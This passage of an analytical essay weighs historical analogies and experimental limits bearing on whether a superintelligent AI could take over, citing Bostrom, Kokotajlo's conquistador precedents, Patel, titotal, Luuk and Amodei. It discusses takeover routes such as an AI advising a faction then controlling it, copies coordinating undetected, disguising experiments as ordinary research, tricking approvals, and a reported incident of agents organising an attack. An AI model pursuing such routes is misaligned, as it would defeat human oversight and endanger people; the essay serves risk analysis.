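People on both sides of the debate also look for evidence in past cases where one group had an advantage over another. They mostly cite human dominance over chimpanzees, the careers of powerful people, and the Spanish conquests in the Americas.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees' survival now depends on what people do, and chimpanzees can do almost nothing about it. Bostrom argues that a fairly small difference in brains caused this. If he is right, a system more intelligent than people might come to dominate them.

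But human dominance is recent. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and people have farmed for only about the last 12,000 years. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) points out that the human lead has grown gradually since the first humans appeared, and faster in recent centuries. Human brains have hardly changed over those centuries, so something else must explain the acceleration. Vinding thinks the lead is as much a product of culture as of biology.

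Early humans were probably more powerful than chimpanzees, since foragers had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Some critics disagree and say that early humans were no more powerful.

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace compares a Stone Age genius with an average American today. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the oceans. The American's advantage comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built over thousands of years. Barak and Edelman similarly say Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and could use more of other people's discoveries, not because he was smarter.

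A simple model shows why passing on knowledge can matter more than individual ability. Suppose each generation discovers an amount d of useful knowledge and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The stock of knowledge K stops growing when losses equal discoveries, so (1 − f)K = d and K = d/(1 − f). A species that passes on half of what it knows never holds more than two generations' worth of discoveries, while one that passes on 99 per cent can build up a hundred. Doubling the rate of discovery only doubles the stock in either case.

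Culture still depends on what individuals can do. As *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* puts it, imitation would be pointless without innovation. Chimpanzees who grow up in human homes don't learn to read textbooks. A small change in brains may have allowed knowledge to start accumulating, after which human power grew over many thousands of years. If so, Bostrom is right that a small difference in brains had enormous consequences. But the next increase in intelligence might not matter as much, because people already accumulate knowledge and there may be no second threshold of this kind.

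A machine that was only as intelligent as a person, and had no access to human culture, would achieve very little. Grace suggests it would produce a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes. But developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have written, which gives the systems access to much of human culture. Developers can also copy what one system has learned to any number of others, whereas people have to teach every child from the beginning, so f in the model would be close to 1.

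The value of exact copying depends on how much knowledge people currently lose. Libraries and the internet already preserve most published science, so the gain there may be small. More knowledge disappears when experienced workers retire, but an AI is also least likely to find that kind of knowledge in writing. Grace gives the example of a factory owner, who can use the knowledge of the people who built the factory even if nobody wrote it down. Copies also tend to share their mistakes, which is probably why KataGo's games against itself never exposed the ring attack.

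Vinding also objects to the comparison because chimpanzees understand almost nothing about human science or politics, while people have general theories of physics and computation that would apply to any future intelligence. Those theories would help people rule out impossible plans, but they would help much less in working out which possible plan an opponent had chosen.

### Intelligent people and powerful people

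The most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent. Some of the best data come from Sweden, where about 90 per cent of men born between 1951 and 1980 took a two-day military assessment at 18 or 19. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the results to the men's later careers.

Each man received a cognitive score from 1 to 9 based on a written test of reasoning and of verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability. The average was 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed men who scored at least 5 and rated them for leadership on the same scale. The table gives averages for several occupations in 2011.

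| Occupation | Cognitive score (men) | Leadership score (men) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |

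Chief executives of large firms scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the average man on a cognitive test, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. But the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors and managed more people. Barak and Edelman cite these figures to support their view that extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy.

The difference between doctors and chief executives is weak evidence for this because most doctors never tried to run a large company, and medical schools select for the kind of ability the test measures. Comparing people within one career partly avoids these problems. In Swedish politics, the average cognitive score was 5.5 for unsuccessful town council candidates, 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that elected politicians scored well above their brothers, so family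 background doesn't explain most of their lead over the population.

Intelligence therefore seems to help people gain power, but it is far from enough. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, including 26,000 chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. About 17 per cent of these executives scored in the top 4 per cent, so a man who scored that high was roughly four times as likely as the average man to run a large company.

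Adams and colleagues then combined cognitive ability, personality and height into one measure, which put the median large-company chief executive in the top 5 per cent. Men in corporate management who scored above that median but never got such a job during the seven years of the study outnumbered the large-company chief executives by more than a hundred to one. This count covered managers throughout the corporate sector. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* wrongly reports that more than a hundred higher-scoring people worked under each top manager, when most of them worked for someone else.

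In his May 2026 essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that so many able people have little power because power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because he leads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that today's training gives AI systems much of this ability, because it concentrates on valuable tasks such as programming.

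Authority also has limits that intelligence may not remove. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus gives the example of Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it with a small circle and relied on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear, so he badly misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight. Elkus argues that an AI without a body would depend on people in the same way, and that they would lie to it, cheat it and change their behaviour once they noticed it was trying to control them. He says this doesn't decisively refute stories of an AI takeover. An AI could also check one person's report against many others, which is often impossible in a dictatorship where people are afraid.

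Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, makes a similar argument about water supply in poor cities. Engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but residents don't want to pay for it, workers fear losing their jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would quickly make the world rich, but a weaker reason to expect a hostile AI to lose, because an attacker who wants to destroy a city's water system doesn't need the cooperation of the people who live there.

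### Why a weak correlation among people settles little

One reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence may matter a great deal even though presidents are not the most intelligent people. Yudkowsky has made a similar point, noting that chimpanzees don't become chief executives. The people in the Swedish data may differ from one another in intelligence far less than any of them would differ from a superintelligence. If so, the link between intelligence and power will look weaker among them than it would across a wider range of minds, an effect statisticians call restriction of range.

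Suppose intelligence and power had a correlation of 0.7 across a very wide range of minds. Then 49% of the variation in power would go with intelligence, because that share is the square of the correlation. The other 51% would come from everything else, such as luck, ambition and inherited position.

Suppose the standard deviation of intelligence in another group is only a quarter of that size. The variation in power due to intelligence depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it falls to a sixteenth of 0.49, or about 0.03. If the other influences still contribute 0.51, the total is about 0.54. Intelligence then accounts for less than 6 per cent of the variation in power, and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, is only about 0.24.

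In this example, a given increase in intelligence adds as much power in the narrow group as in the wide one. The correlation is lower in the narrow group because its members differ less in intelligence, while luck and everything else vary just as much.

So a weak correlation among people is compatible with the claim that a much more intelligent system would win, but it doesn't support that claim, because the 0.7 correlation across the wide range was an assumption. If that correlation were 0.3, the same narrowing would reduce it to about 0.08. Extra intelligence might also stop helping at some point above the best humans, and data on people wouldn't reveal this. Adams and colleagues found that chief executives' pay rose almost in a straight line with their measured traits. This suggests that the benefits don't obviously level off within the human range, but it doesn't show how far beyond that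 range the trend continues.

A superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at many skills that Patel distinguishes from scientific ability, such as persuasion and negotiation, which could help it win trust. But people also consider who is asking when they grant authority, and they might refuse to let an AI hold office or have a bank account however well it argued.

### The conquistadors

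The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 16th century are the usual examples of a small force defeating a much larger one. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of them to argue that a takeover doesn't require starting out stronger than the rest of the world combined.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital as a guest and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 the inhabitants drove him out, and his force suffered heavy losses. He returned to attack the city in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, and defeated a force of 80,000 to 300,000.

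Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors while they fought several rebellions, and gained complete control only in 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although some of his opponents had more cannons.

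Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades.

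In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. An invader wins a small battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next one. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, between one in 200 and one in 80 of Cortés's soldiers were Spanish. An AI might similarly begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up in control of it.

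Matthew Barnett objected in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. People there had no immunity to smallpox and other diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa. Smallpox weakened the Aztec army before the final assault. It reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his successor, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found. Barnett added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that had devastated the Americas.

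Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. Afonso's success is his best evidence that it holds more widely, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to it. But Afonso wanted to hold ports rather than rule whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. His success therefore doesn't show that they could have won without disease.

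Existing divisions also helped the invaders. A commenter on the talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, explains that many peoples in the region were hostile to one another and looked for allies, and some used the Spanish against the strongest local power. The Spanish then left many native rulers and tribute systems in place, so in some areas they just replaced the Aztecs as overlords. For the Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the warriors, the fall of Tenochtitlán was partly their own victory.

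The historical record also probably makes the invaders look more capable than they were. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike, so their readers could easily overrate Spanish cunning. The famous expeditions are also the ones that succeeded. Answering a question after his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro nearly did too.

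The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas show that a small group can sometimes take over a much larger society when it has better weapons, relevant experience and many local allies. They are poor evidence about intelligence, because there is no reason to think the Spanish were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. That is possible, but the conquests can't confirm it.

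They were also regional. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk observed that large premodern empires rarely grew much beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire reached about 110 million before it split in a war of succession. If every conquest had made the next one easier without limit, somebody would have ruled the whole world. Slow communication and rivalry among commanders probably kept empires from growing further, and an AI made up of many copies of itself might have less trouble with both.

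### Individual and national test scores

Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, Patel also says that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. He thinks this is because the benefits of intelligence spread to other people, since societies with higher average IQs save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

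The national figures are much less reliable than the Swedish ones. Critics object that the averages for some poor countries come from small or unrepresentative samples. They also point out that schooling and health raise test scores, so wealth may cause high scores as well as result from them.

Even with perfect data, scores and income would probably correlate more strongly across countries than across individuals, because much of the luck that makes one person richer than another cancels out in an average over millions of people. The national correlation could therefore be strong even if each person's intelligence benefited only that person. To support Patel's explanation, evidence would have to show that a given difference in scores goes with a larger difference in income between countries than between individuals, and that schooling, health or history doesn't explain why.

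Patel's main point doesn't depend on these figures. No individual could design and build a modern computer chip alone, but some societies can.

### A single system with many copies

Patel expects AI-run firms to outcompete everyone else, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting the world. One reader of his essay replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it has learned. Another reader described thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals in ways that people might not detect.

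If they are right, a society is the closest comparison for an AI that runs as many copies. A chief executive has one body and 24 hours a day, and needs other people to do almost everything. A large population of copies could divide up the work, check each other's results and pool their knowledge, as a society does. The Swedish data are weak evidence of what such a population could achieve.

It is less certain that the copies would work together as well as a society does. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents organised themselves without instructions, but many never joined the attack. Copies might trust one another more easily than people do, since they could have the same goals. But they would also have the same blind spots, whereas people in a society can correct each other because they have different experiences.

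How much an AI system can accomplish depends greatly on how many copies of it are running. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann among them. She thinks a system somewhat more intelligent than a person could save a good deal of work on one project, but could not match a whole society without operating on that scale. A few copies on a rented server would therefore be more like a small team of brilliant people than a society.

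Several hundred million copies of an AI, the number Karnofsky considers, would be more like a country. But the copies would at first have no factories and no hands to build them with, and most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories. The copies would also lack land and a government that other countries recognise. The AI would have to acquire these things or find people willing to provide them.

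## Learning new physical facts takes experiments and time

If a plan depends on a physical fact that nobody has measured, the agent may have to wait for a test. The time such tests take limits progress however well the agent thinks, and this limit is called the experimental bottleneck. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a superintelligence would avoid most of this delay. Their most ambitious example is nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules.

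### The nanotechnology argument

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with living cells, which show that tiny machines can copy themselves and follow instructions. Algae are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins. Proteins can help build things that aren't protein, such as bone.

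Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than cells, because evolution is a poor designer. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage, which is large, takes about 768 generations (2 ln(100,000)/0.03) to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has to work through small changes that are each useful on their own. If an improvement needs five genes that each occur in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so selection can hardly favour the combination. Giraffes still have a nerve that runs from the brain down the neck, round the aorta and back up to the throat, because shortening it would take several changes at once.

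Living things are built mostly from proteins, which weak forces hold in shape, and much stronger materials exist. In 1998 Robert Freitas calculated that an artificial blood cell made of diamond or a similar crystal could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) had already described machines that would place atoms in exact positions and could copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first AI to have such machines could plausibly destroy all its competitors, human or artificial, even if its lead were only a few months.

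They think inventing these machines would mostly take thinking, and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess, and say their book's argument doesn't depend on it, because humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology were possible.

Cells are strong evidence that machines made of protein can copy themselves in water. The evidence for diamond machines is weaker because it consists of calculations about things nobody has built. A shortage of materials could also limit them. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a machine made largely of a rare material would have trouble getting enough of it to copy itself outside controlled conditions, and that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

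Even if physics permits such machines, we can't infer from that how long it would take to build one. Birds showed that flight was possible, but inventors spent centuries trying to fly. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a speck of material about an eighth of a millimetre wide. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is nearly five times as wide as that speck and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly cite Feynman's lecture as a success for reasoning from physics. But the industry that made computers smaller, despite huge budgets, still hasn't reached what he showed to be possible. A superintelligence might be far quicker, but we can't work out how much quicker from Feynman's kind of calculation.

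### An attempt to build with diamond

Some researchers tried to build Drexler's machines. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), by titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to place atoms on diamond one step at a time, then assemble complex structures, then run many assemblers at once, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030.

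Almost all of their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale, the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it, which titotal compares to laying bricks by gluing one's hand to each brick. The simulations suggested that two such tools would fuse if their tips met. In simulated placements, a germanium tip failed four times out of five and a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. When simulations disagree like this, only an experiment can show which is right.

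The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few blurred images of its surface. On silicon, a damaged microscope tip can be restored by pressing it against the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The team turned to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any atoms on diamond.

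At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that machines like Drexler's are at least 60 years away, if anyone ever builds them. That rate is very low, since one small team worked on diamond for less than a year. The guess is therefore little help in predicting how long a large effort would take, and even less help for a superintelligence. titotal considers AI only over about the next decade and assumes that it doesn't rapidly improve itself. In that period, titotal expects AI to speed up calculations and some laboratory work, while people still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed.

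The story is better evidence about which obstacles a designer can foresee by thinking. Researchers spent years on theory to work out the tool's shape, then stopped because they could not see the surface well enough to tell whether an atom had landed on it. A more intelligent designer might have foreseen this problem from the published literature and started with silicon, but it would still have needed a working microscope.

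Several commenters thought titotal had attacked an inessential example. One pointed out that highly engineered bacteria could be deadly without any diamond. Another replied that people who keep a conclusion but replace the mechanism behind it should become at least a little less confident, especially if they had proposed the first mechanism many times. This seems right if the example was part of the reason for the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say theirs was not, so if diamond machines don't work, that would rule out one route to victory without affecting their other reasons.

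### How long new technologies have taken

*Contra EY*, a June 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, uses historical examples to estimate the delay. Some engineering projects that built on decades of earlier work were quick. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The post gives much longer periods for technologies with little earlier work behind them. The Wright brothers took 4 years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production followed 23 years later. It took 63 years to get from the first working submarine to one that sank a warship, and 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine.

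The post predicts from these cases that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour. A commenter disputes the method, arguing that the years should be counted from when someone begins deliberate work on the problem. Some of the technologies made no progress for decades because few people were working on them, and others had to wait for better materials. An AI would also begin with today's physics and chemistry, which the inventors of the first submarines did not have.

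The 30-year figure may also overstate the time an attacker needs, because most of the periods end when a technology is cheap or common, and an attacker may need only one device that works. For the aeroplane, that would cut 27 years to 4. But a weapon meant to defeat humanity has to work reliably on a large scale, and a first prototype rarely does. These examples make it hard to believe that a major new technology could be developed within days, but they don't show whether a very capable AI would take one year or twenty.

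The post also cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips. Chip density has grown at a roughly constant rate since 1971, but sustaining that rate has come to take 18 times as much research effort. If other fields are similar, a large increase in thinking could bring a much smaller increase in progress. But the added effort came mostly from more people of the same ability, and more intelligent researchers might not face the same decline in productivity.

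### Using thought to save experiments

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the effect of slow experiments to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. They consider it possible that AI systems could think 10,000 times as fast as people, in which case a one-week experiment would feel like a wait of about 190 years.

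They answer that a mind with so much time to think would use it to find ways to learn from fewer and faster tests. It might find that old measurements already contain the answer. It might replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run at the same time, or run a complicated experiment that settles several questions at once and separate the results afterwards. It could also design equipment that would work whichever of its best guesses was true, and skip the test. People already plan more carefully when testing is expensive. Designers of space probes spend years getting everything right before launch, rather than fixing problems after release as software engineers do.

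One example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because its methods kept improving. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that a project can speed up its own work by improving its methods, and that the same work would have gone much faster with the later equipment. But developing that equipment and getting it to work took most of the 13 years.

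Their other example is the general theory of relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, more than three years before the eclipse observations of 1919 tested it on new data. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained a known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of learning more from old data by thinking, but it depended on astronomers having measured Mercury's orbit very precisely, and nobody has comparable measurements for most molecules that don't exist yet. Einstein is also famous because he was right, so to know how far to trust reasoning from little data, we would need to count the theories that seemed as convincing but turned out to be wrong.

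### Simulation needs data from the real world

An AI might try to replace physical tests with computer simulations. A reader of the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that an AI could learn to solve many real-world problems by practising in a simulation of the physical world, much as AlphaZero learned chess. Lee replied in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that chess on a computer is the real game, but landing a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than landing a real one.

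Simulation works for simple mechanical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the skill carried over to a real hand with some caveats. Simulation gets harder when the outcome depends on details that the simulator leaves out. By 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and it needed the real miles to check whether the simulation was realistic.

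Lee's rocket example shows why the problem is hard to avoid. No computer can simulate a whole rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out, which requires knowing how rockets fail. If they don't know that fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, they may fail to account for it in both the design and the simulator, and the simulated flight will then show no problem. In a war, an AI would also lack facts such as where the other side keeps its troops, which it couldn't work out from physics.

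Chemistry is also hard to simulate. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but solving them exactly takes far too much computing for anything but very small systems. Simulations therefore use approximations, and good ones can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer, according to titotal. Researchers learn which approximations they can trust by comparing their results with experiments.

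Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It solved the problem without the enormous computers that critics had told him even a superintelligence would need. But AlphaFold learned from the shapes of well over a hundred thousand proteins, which laboratories had measured over several decades. Its success shows that a program can sometimes replace new experiments when people have already done a great many similar ones. No such collection of measurements exists for diamond machines.

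*Contra EY* adds that AlphaFold could not predict how several proteins fit together, and concludes that an AI would need decades of laboratory work to design a factory out of proteins. Later versions of AlphaFold do predict such combinations. A commenter also pointed out that a designer doesn't have to understand every protein and can use only those whose behaviour it can predict, even if the design gets larger and clumsier. Engineers do this when they choose a well-known steel over a better but unfamiliar alloy. Using predictable parts reduces the number of tests considerably, if enough of them exist for the job.

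### Luuk's model of search and testing

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on the experimental bottleneck. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models an agent that faces a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. A fraction r of them are productive, meaning that a test would confirm them and increase what the agent can do. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best productive hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. The probability that its next test succeeds is therefore

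π = β + (1 − β)r

An agent needs 1/π tests on average for each success. If every test takes the same time, the speed-up from greater intelligence is the ratio of the two agents' values of π. Suppose the stronger agent has β = 0.9 and the weaker one has β = 0.1. If the share of hypotheses that are productive, r, is one in ten, their values of π are 0.91 and 0.19, and the stronger agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If r is one in a hundred, the values are 0.901 and 0.109, and the ratio is about 8.3. As r approaches zero, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

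Intelligence therefore helps most when good hypotheses are rare, because a weaker agent can do almost as well by guessing when nearly every hypothesis is productive. Luuk thinks this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects an AI to develop new physical technology within days. Intelligence adds little if the problem is easy, and if the problem is hard enough for intelligence to matter, the agent still has to wait for each necessary test.

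He also ran simulations in which some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others. In the four settings below, the agent starts out knowing little, and there are nine useless hypotheses for every one that might be productive. A physical test takes 100 units of time and a digital test takes 1. In the settings with approvals, ten of the most important tests need authorisation, so they take 20 times as long if digital and 5 times as long if physical.

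| Setting | Time at β = 0.1 | Time at β = 0.9 | Time at β = 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

An agent that always chooses the best available test needs 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Luuk treats the longer time as a minimum that greater intelligence can't reduce. The ratio of about 96 to 1 mostly reflects his choice to make each physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one, though the physical problems were also somewhat harder. The simulation shows what follows if real experiments are that slow, but it isn't evidence that they are.

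Approvals slow the more intelligent agent by a larger factor. In the digital setting, its time rises nearly fivefold, from 10.5 to 51.5, while the less intelligent agent's time rises by a factor of 1.6. The less intelligent agent was already spending most of its time on useless tests, so a delay of similar length increases its total by a smaller proportion. The more intelligent agent still finishes in about a third of the time the other takes. The model assumes that the agent can't trick anyone into giving approval or bypass it.

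### What the model leaves out

The ceiling of 9 comes from the values of β that Luuk chose, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. If theirs were 0.01 rather than 0.1, the ceiling for an agent with a β of 0.9 would be 90. Luuk's simulations include an agent that chooses almost entirely at random, and the stronger agent beats it by a factor of up to 82. So the model gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be at most nine times as fast as people.

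The model also keeps the length of a test fixed, which Luuk calls its strongest assumption. He defends it by arguing that an agent would have to develop and check any better method by experiment, which also takes time. But the agent only has to develop the method once and can then use it for every later test. Suppose a project needs ten consecutive tests of 100 units of time each, or 1,000 units in total. If the agent first uses two such tests to develop a method ten times as fast, the project takes 300 units, with 200 for developing the method and 100 for the ten tests. Luuk accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

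Each test in the model also answers one yes-or-no question about one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would add little, because an agent with β = 1 already runs almost no unnecessary tests. But that agent is the best only among agents that test one hypothesis at a time. If one experiment could settle twenty questions together, an agent that ran it would finish long before one that ran twenty perfectly chosen tests one by one.

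Running tests in parallel would also shorten the work. The total time would then depend on the longest chain of tests in which each must wait for the one before it. Suppose there are ten tests and each takes 100 units of time. If the longest chain has three tests and the other seven can run alongside it, the work would take 300 units instead of 1,000.

Parallel tests can help the less intelligent side even more. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the agent at β = 0.1 needs about nine tests for each success. If it runs ten independently chosen tests at once, at least one succeeds about 68 per cent of the time, so it needs about 1.5 rounds. The agent at β = 0.9, testing one hypothesis per round, needs about 1.1 rounds, so it has lost most of its advantage. People would initially own the world's laboratories, so they could make up for worse guesses by testing more of them, as long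 as they knew what they were competing to find.

Part of Luuk's argument survives these changes. Total time still can't be shorter than the longest chain of dependent tests, each done as quickly as possible. A more intelligent agent can find shorter chains and quicker tests, but it still has to wait for the events each test is meant to observe.

The bottleneck matters only for plans that need new physical facts, as Luuk acknowledges. He describes two other routes to a rapid catastrophe. In one, the agent only has to combine existing knowledge. In the other, the decisive steps are digital, such as breaking into computer systems, where a test may take less than a second. In both cases, he thinks safety depends mainly on how much control the agent can gain over machines and institutions. The takeover scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not assume that the AI can build things atom by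 atom, so criticism of nanotechnology does not refute it.

### What limits very intelligent researchers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Luuk's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a further increase in intelligence would help with a particular task. He gives the analogy of an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes.

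He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent agent:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Particle physicists, for example, have many clever theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger particle accelerator built sooner. He also thinks that most of these limits loosen over time. An agent might at first wait months for animal experiments, then later develop a way to learn the same things from cells in a dish.

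He expects large gains in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes in general, largely because no one had thought of it.

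Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and his company sells the technology he is describing. His examples also come from discoveries that worked. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many odd facts about bacteria, and a researcher who followed up every one would have spent most of their time on dead ends. A more intelligent researcher would presumably choose better, which is what β represents in Luuk's model, but the examples don't show how much better.

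A LessWrong reader of Amodei's essay questioned whether the returns must fall, asking how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei doesn't claim this, and he expects agents to find ways around many of them. The two disagree about how long that would take, and Amodei's list of bottlenecks isn't enough to determine who is right.

His framework is about AI systems that work openly with people, and a hostile AI would face different limits. It could ignore laws on clinical trials, but it couldn't openly order a thousand experiments or ask for a new research centre. A commenter on *Contra EY* thought the need for secrecy might greatly constrain its trial and error. If people trusted it, though, it could use laboratories openly for as long as its experiments looked like ordinary research.

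### Results from real laboratories

Laboratory work also takes practical skill that people rarely write down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice could replace that skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks either with access to AI chatbots or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

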